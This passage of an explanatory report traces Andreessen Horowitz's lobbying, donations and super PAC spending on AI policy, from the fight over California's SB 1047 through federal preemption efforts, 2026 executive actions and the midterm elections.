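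Y Combinator had wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful, saying only that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases," which was true. Ramaswamy agreed that perjury requires purposeful conduct but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about uncertain harms. Their lawyers, he argued, would tell them to list every risk imaginable, and such a list would be of little use to the state.

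Wiener also said that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it would apply to any developer doing business there. Ramaswamy replied that the bill's text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. He also argued that the bill put an unconstitutional burden on trade between states, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies could avoid the bill by moving.

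The dispute over open models was about the wording of the bill's shutdown requirement. Nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded, and Wiener said he had amended the bill to make clear that developers would not have to. Ramaswamy noticed that the definition made this exception for modified copies of a model but not for the original. He was right about the text he quoted, and the version the legislature passed limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

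In mid-August Wiener amended the bill again, after working with Anthropic. He dropped the perjury penalty and the new agency, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. These changes dealt with several of Ramaswamy's objections, but the firm still opposed the bill.

Its deeper objection was to regulating developers at all. Ramaswamy repeated Andreessen's argument that the worst misuses were already crimes, and added that American software companies had succeeded because they could develop products without needing the government's permission. Wiener complained that neither firm had said how else to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Ramaswamy's letter offered no specific alternative, saying only that rules should focus on "minimizing the risk of negative outcomes." The two men disagreed mainly about whether to rely on punishing misuse after it happened, so changing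 the thresholds would not have settled their dispute.

### The veto and the firm's part in it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). In his veto message he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

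The first reason is close to the firm's view that the law should regulate how AI is used. But Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That is an argument for covering more developers, whereas the firm had complained that the bill would cover too many.

Roll Call (2024) reported that Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for siding with "California Dynamism." The firm had paid Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to lobby against the bill. Axiom's founding partners include Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* in Transformer, an AI newsletter that supported the bill. These facts show that the firm tried to influence the governor and had a good way to reach him, but not that it changed his mind.

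Too many other people wanted the same result. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Ron Conway, an investor and longtime supporter of Newsom, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The firm may have helped indirectly. *Lies and deception*, a critique in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, noted that Pelosi cited criticisms by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had also founded World Labs, a startup that a16z had invested in. But she was an eminent researcher with her own reasons for defending open models, and Pelosi could have found other experts who agreed with her.

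The list of opponents is also a problem for the Little Tech agenda. If big companies use safety rules to shut out startups, Meta, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed a law that applied to them and their few potential rivals, but they fought it. OpenAI did say it wanted federal regulation instead, Fortune (2024) reported, so the theory may still explain what some large companies want from Congress, though it does not explain what happened in California.

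### Why the founders endorsed Trump

On July 16, 2024, eleven days after they published the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on a 90-minute podcast. "Sorry Mom, I know you're going to be mad at me for this," Horowitz said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported that the two men warned that Biden's regulators could crush startups and put the United States on the same path as Germany or even Argentina.

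Their complaint about crypto was the most concrete. The SEC had sued several large crypto companies, including Coinbase, arguing that many tokens were unregistered securities. The industry had asked for rules written for tokens, and the agency mostly answered that existing law was clear enough. The firm's crypto funds stood to gain a great deal from a friendlier SEC.

They exaggerated the threat from taxes. Biden had proposed that households worth more than $100 million pay at least 25 percent of their income in tax each year, counting gains on assets they had not sold as income. The agenda said that this "would absolutely kill" startups and the venture capital industry. Most founders of young companies have far less than that, and the proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in private companies put off much of the tax. It would have affected very successful founders and investors, including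 Andreessen, whose fortune Forbes put at $1.9 billion in 2026. It might have made them less willing to fund startups, a much smaller effect than the agenda claimed.

Andreessen later said that meetings with Biden officials about AI in May 2024 had helped persuade him to back Trump. That December, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying," according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He said the officials told him not to bother funding AI startups because the government would work with two or three large companies and control them closely.

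No transcript of the meetings is public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had also met Biden officials, disputed Andreessen's description. The administration's public actions also fit it poorly. In July 2024 the Commerce Department finished the study of open-weight models that Biden had ordered. It advised against restricting them for now, but wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks. That advice protected models that many startups depend on. An official may still have said something like what Andreessen remembers, but it did not become policy.

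### Donations to both sides

Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC that supported Trump, and $844,600 to a committee that raised money for Trump and the Republican Party. In spring 2025, he gave $3 million to MAGA Inc., another pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Revolving Door Project.

Horowitz changed course after Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Fortune (2024) reported that in an October 2024 memo, seen by Bloomberg, he told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to support her and called her "a great friend to both of us." He presented the donation as a personal decision. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, lists an undated $2.5 million gift from him to Black PAC, a group that mobilizes Black voters for Democrats.

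The firm itself gave $47 million to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, and its two affiliates for the 2024 elections. That was far more than either founder spent on the presidential race, and about 17 times what the firm spent on federal lobbying in 2023 and 2024 combined. One affiliate supports Republicans and the other supports Democrats, which is consistent with the agenda's single-issue test. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. Fortune (2025) reported that it also helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of crypto. Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto, so voters were not judging the industry's case, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry might lose them an election.

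On November 6, the day after the election, the firm put more than $23 million into crypto super PACs, according to a New York Times report relayed by Coinlive. That money could only affect later races. Fairshake became the model for Leading the Future, the AI super PAC that the firm helped launch in 2025.

### From the firm to the government

In December 2024 Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, helping to choose staff and shape policy. He called himself an "unpaid intern" at the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal workforce. He later joined the president's council of science advisers.

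Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at the firm, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and held the post until he announced his departure in June 2026. His appointment started a quarrel among Trump's supporters, some of whom attacked him for wanting more skilled immigration, which the firm's agenda also supported. Scott Kupor, who had been at the firm since its founding, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Krishnan's job dealt directly with AI rules and Kupor's had very little to do with them, so Krishnan's appointment is stronger evidence of influence on AI policy.

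Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The firm had wanted this, but the Republican Party had already promised it in its platform before the founders announced their endorsement. With the federal rules gone, the states became the main source of new AI law. In April 2025 a16z and Y Combinator helped launch the American Innovators Network, which lobbies against state AI bills on behalf of startups. The network later pushed for federal preemption, a national law that would override state rules. In 2026 it criticized an Illinois safety bill that an affiliate of Leading the Future supported. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested that a16z was trying "to hedge its bets."

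Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws within weeks of the network's launch. On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's large tax and spending bill, 215 to 214. It contained a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The firm supported the moratorium, arguing that a startup cannot afford to follow fifty different sets of rules. This is a fair argument, because conflicting laws are harder on a company with few lawyers.

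But the largest companies wanted the moratorium as well. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* described it as heavily backed by Big Tech and counted $36 million in lobbying on all subjects by eight large technology companies in the first half of 2025. The moratorium also went much further than "regulate use, not development." It would have stopped states from enforcing many laws written for particular uses of AI, such as hiring decisions, though they could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud, and some criminal laws. Congress offered no national rules to replace the blocked laws.

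In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill. State attorneys general and many Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

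## Influence in the White House and spending on elections, August 2025 to December 2026

On August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, a16z and other Silicon Valley investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that aimed to change who sits in Congress. It had more than $100 million in pledges. Other early backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025).

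### How Leading the Future works

The network's lead committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It passes money to other super PACs, one for each party and one for candidates who favor data centers. An affiliated 501(c)(4) organization, Build American AI, campaigns on AI policy and does not have to name its donors. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics.

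| Committee | Focus | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democrats | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supporters of data centers | $2.5 million |

The backers copied this design from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Like Fairshake, the network was meant to reward friends in both parties and scare off opponents. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

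The ads are not always about AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, a "MAGA warrior." The closest the ad came to mentioning AI was saying that he supported investment in technology to "defeat China," the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination.

The firm announced its support for the network, but the founders supplied the money. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025 and another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026. Their $50 million is two-thirds of the $75.1 million that the lead committee raised, and the Brockmans gave most of the rest. Citation Needed credits a16z with $50 million, but this is the same money, since every gift in that total is in a founder's name. By contrast, a16z's contributions to Fairshake had come from the firm itself.

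The network claims to have raised much more than it has reported in its filings. In April 2026 it announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By then it had reported about $76 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). This included $50.8 million for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and the founders' second $25 million. Pledges and gifts to Build American AI could explain most of the difference, but outsiders cannot check this.

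Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A super PAC must report whom it pays, but if it pays a company that passes the money on, the public may learn only that company's name. A watchdog group alleges that the payments broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

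John O'Farrell, the first general partner the firm hired, criticized the spending in a June 2026 New York Times essay titled *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. He argued that the technology industry had once believed in open competition and debate, and that some of his friends and former partners were now threatening that belief.

### A federal law and an order against the states

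While the network raised money, the firm published a plan for federal AI legislation in mid-December 2025. *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, a Bloomberg investigation by Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), describes the plan. The law would require developers to disclose some facts about their models, such as their intended use, and would include protections for children. Otherwise, it would punish people who misuse AI. It would also replace many state laws, and would continue to do so after Trump left office.

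The disclosure rule is a small departure from "regulate use, not development," because it applies to developers whether or not anyone misuses their models. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, objected that developers would have to reveal only the most basic information and that the plan did not address the dangers of AI. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were using the plan as the starting point for a bill.

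The firm was less willing to compromise than some much larger companies. Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers that they could accept some federal standards, while a16z rejected any significant new rules on building AI. Ramaswamy argued that big companies have the lawyers and compliance budgets to handle such compromises, and a startup of a few people does not. This is the best argument for the firm's stubbornness, though a law that exempted small developers would also solve the problem.

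In December 2025 Republican leaders also tried to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. A senior Republican aide said that McCune was the first person outside government they called about it. He supported the idea and helped coordinate with Senator Ted Cruz, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. The attempt failed, as the moratorium had.

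Trump then signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied mainly on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. A person close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had helped draft it. The firm wanted something like it. Andreessen had written on X the month before that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," according to the Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*.

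The order also used a legal argument that the firm had been promoting and that Ramaswamy had made against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. Under this doctrine, a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The usual test is whether a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. If it does, a judge strikes the law down.

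In an essay on this test, a16z argued that judges have no good way to measure a state law's costs or benefits, and that policymakers could help by supplying evidence, as the order called for. But judges who cannot measure these also have little reason to strike the law down, and an administration that has already decided to fight these laws is not a neutral source of evidence.

### The "first outside call"

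By early 2026 the firm was "regularly the first outside call" that top White House officials and senior Republican aides made on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Andreessen often spoke to Trump by phone, and Sacks frequently met the firm's government affairs staff. Congressional aides took the firm's lobbyists more seriously because they believed the firm was close to Sacks and to Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner working in the White House.

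One former White House official claimed that the firm could veto practically any AI proposal. The Revolving Door Project reports this as a claim about McCune personally. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that only Trump had a veto over policy and that only the interests of the American people guided him. McCune also said that Trump alone had made the administration's AI policy.

The claim of a veto comes from one unnamed person. The account of the phone calls is better supported, because several current and former aides gave it and it fits what happened with the defense bill. But being called first did not guarantee the outcome, since McCune backed the provision and Congress still left it out.

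The firm was also preparing in case Democrats regained power. In spring 2025 Andreessen and Chris Dixon, who leads the firm's crypto investing, accepted an invitation from moderate Democrats to a policy conference on AI and crypto.

### The administration changes course

In 2024 the founders had dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey and discussed his AI policy. Horowitz recalled him saying that AI "is very scary, but we absolutely have to win" against China. Both founders were delighted by his promise to repeal Biden's order on AI, and he kept that promise. For more than a year after that, his administration mostly did what they wanted on AI.

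In spring 2026, people in the administration who wanted AI developed as fast as possible were losing influence, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks had left his post for a seat on the president's council of science advisers. But they could still delay policy. On May 21 Trump postponed an order on AI after speaking to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The article did not mention a16z among those who had lobbied him.

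On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, warned that the system could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Scientific American called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier approach.

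Ten days later the government went much further, using export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for every user and said the government had not given it specific details of the danger, according to a Reuters report reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). According to Masnick (2026), Amazon had alerted the government to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The administration also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

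These actions were much closer to what Andreessen had accused Biden's officials of planning than anything Biden did. Yet the founders said little, and by the end of June Techdirt described their response as "crickets." At about the time of the action against Anthropic, Andreessen posted an ironic piece about AI regulation, joking that similar regulators in the past would have banned horse-drawn carriages. Coinlive reported that he drew no single conclusion, and treated the Anthropic news as a separate matter.

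Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, concluded that Andreessen and Horowitz had wanted access all along and had never cared much about policy. He pointed to the podcast on which they endorsed Trump, where they complained that Biden would not meet them and that Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They also described their three-hour dinner with Trump and their friendship with his family.

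Masnick has good evidence that access mattered to the founders, but this does not show that policy was unimportant to them. Lobbyists seek meetings in order to change policy, and the founders did get the repeal of Biden's order and the attack on state laws. The events of June 2026 support the narrower criticism that access did not protect the founders when the president changed his mind, and that they were reluctant to criticize him for it.

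One could also defend their silence by citing Horowitz's remark on the same podcast: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." Someone who believes this could accept government checks on models that are very good at hacking. But neither founder appears to have made that case in public, and doing so would have meant conceding that the government may restrict a model before anyone has used it to do serious harm.

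Trump returned to a lighter approach in September 2026. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The one-page pact commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding," which implies that it has no legal force. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire their auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

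Andreessen Horowitz does not appear to have commented on the accord. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that panelists at an investment meeting in San Francisco, one of a series of events the firm organized in October, praised the government's support for the industry. A voluntary accord suits the firm better than compulsory audits like those in SB 1047. But Trump made the accord with six large companies and no startups, the kind of arrangement that Andreessen had feared from Biden.

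### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Bores had agreed that the law's strictest parts should apply only to the biggest developers, and he asked a16z how to define a small one. He told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm suggested any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products, a limit he said would have exempted practically every company on Earth. If his account is accurate, it is strong evidence against the firm's claim to speak only for startups.

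The American Innovators Network, which a16z helped set up, spent more than $350,000 in New York against AI safety legislation. After lobbying by a16z and other technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker version, which takes effect in January 2027.

Bores then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million to defeat him in the primary. The network spent so little against all other candidates combined that its total spending against candidates still rounds to $8.2 million.

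A rival network, Public First, defended him. It supports stronger AI safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The complaint about secret money also applies to Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors.

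The two networks' policies are also closer than their attacks on each other suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's House website. They differ most on state laws. Leading the Future wants a national standard to replace them, while Public First Action opposes federal efforts to block them "without adequate federal safeguards," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

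Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from campaign filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race. That would put Public First's share at about $13 million, though Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million. On June 23, 2026, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

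Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress. He lost, but the seat went to another supporter of AI safety. It is hard to say whether the group's ads made the difference, since the other side spent more. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

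Most voters probably cared more about other issues. Fortune (2026) reported that in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

The money may have mattered more to politicians than to voters. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, said that everyone he spoke to knew about the $100 million and felt that the network could use it against them at any time. If lawmakers drop AI bills for that reason, election results will not show it. In Utah, however, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, criticized the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, and won.

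### The November midterms

Leading the Future still held $31 million in July, Axios reported, but by October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. It spent about $10 million in total on the November election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs on all sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending on races, including primaries, into contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become, especially data center construction.

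The network spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Estimates of the network's spending on Graham differ, from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, partly because some of the money went to her primary runoff. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network had also spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, and that she then lost to the incumbent Democrat.

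The results were less decisive than Public First claimed when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so Graham may have lost because it was a terrible year for Republicans, and two defeats are little evidence. Candidates backed by Public First also lost, including a Republican in Alabama on whom it spent $960,000. Most of the $250 million in White's headline was crypto money, so it doesn't measure Leading the Future's failure. The network itself spent $37.6 million on races over the whole election cycle.

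Its victories in safe seats are equally poor evidence that a super PAC can change an election. Crypto groups have long given modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, a strategy White calls "back the winners," and then advertised their high success rates. Such spending can still be sensible, because the winners will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped them.

In October Sam Altman, whose colleague Brockman was a major donor to the network, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million left, which it can spend on later elections.
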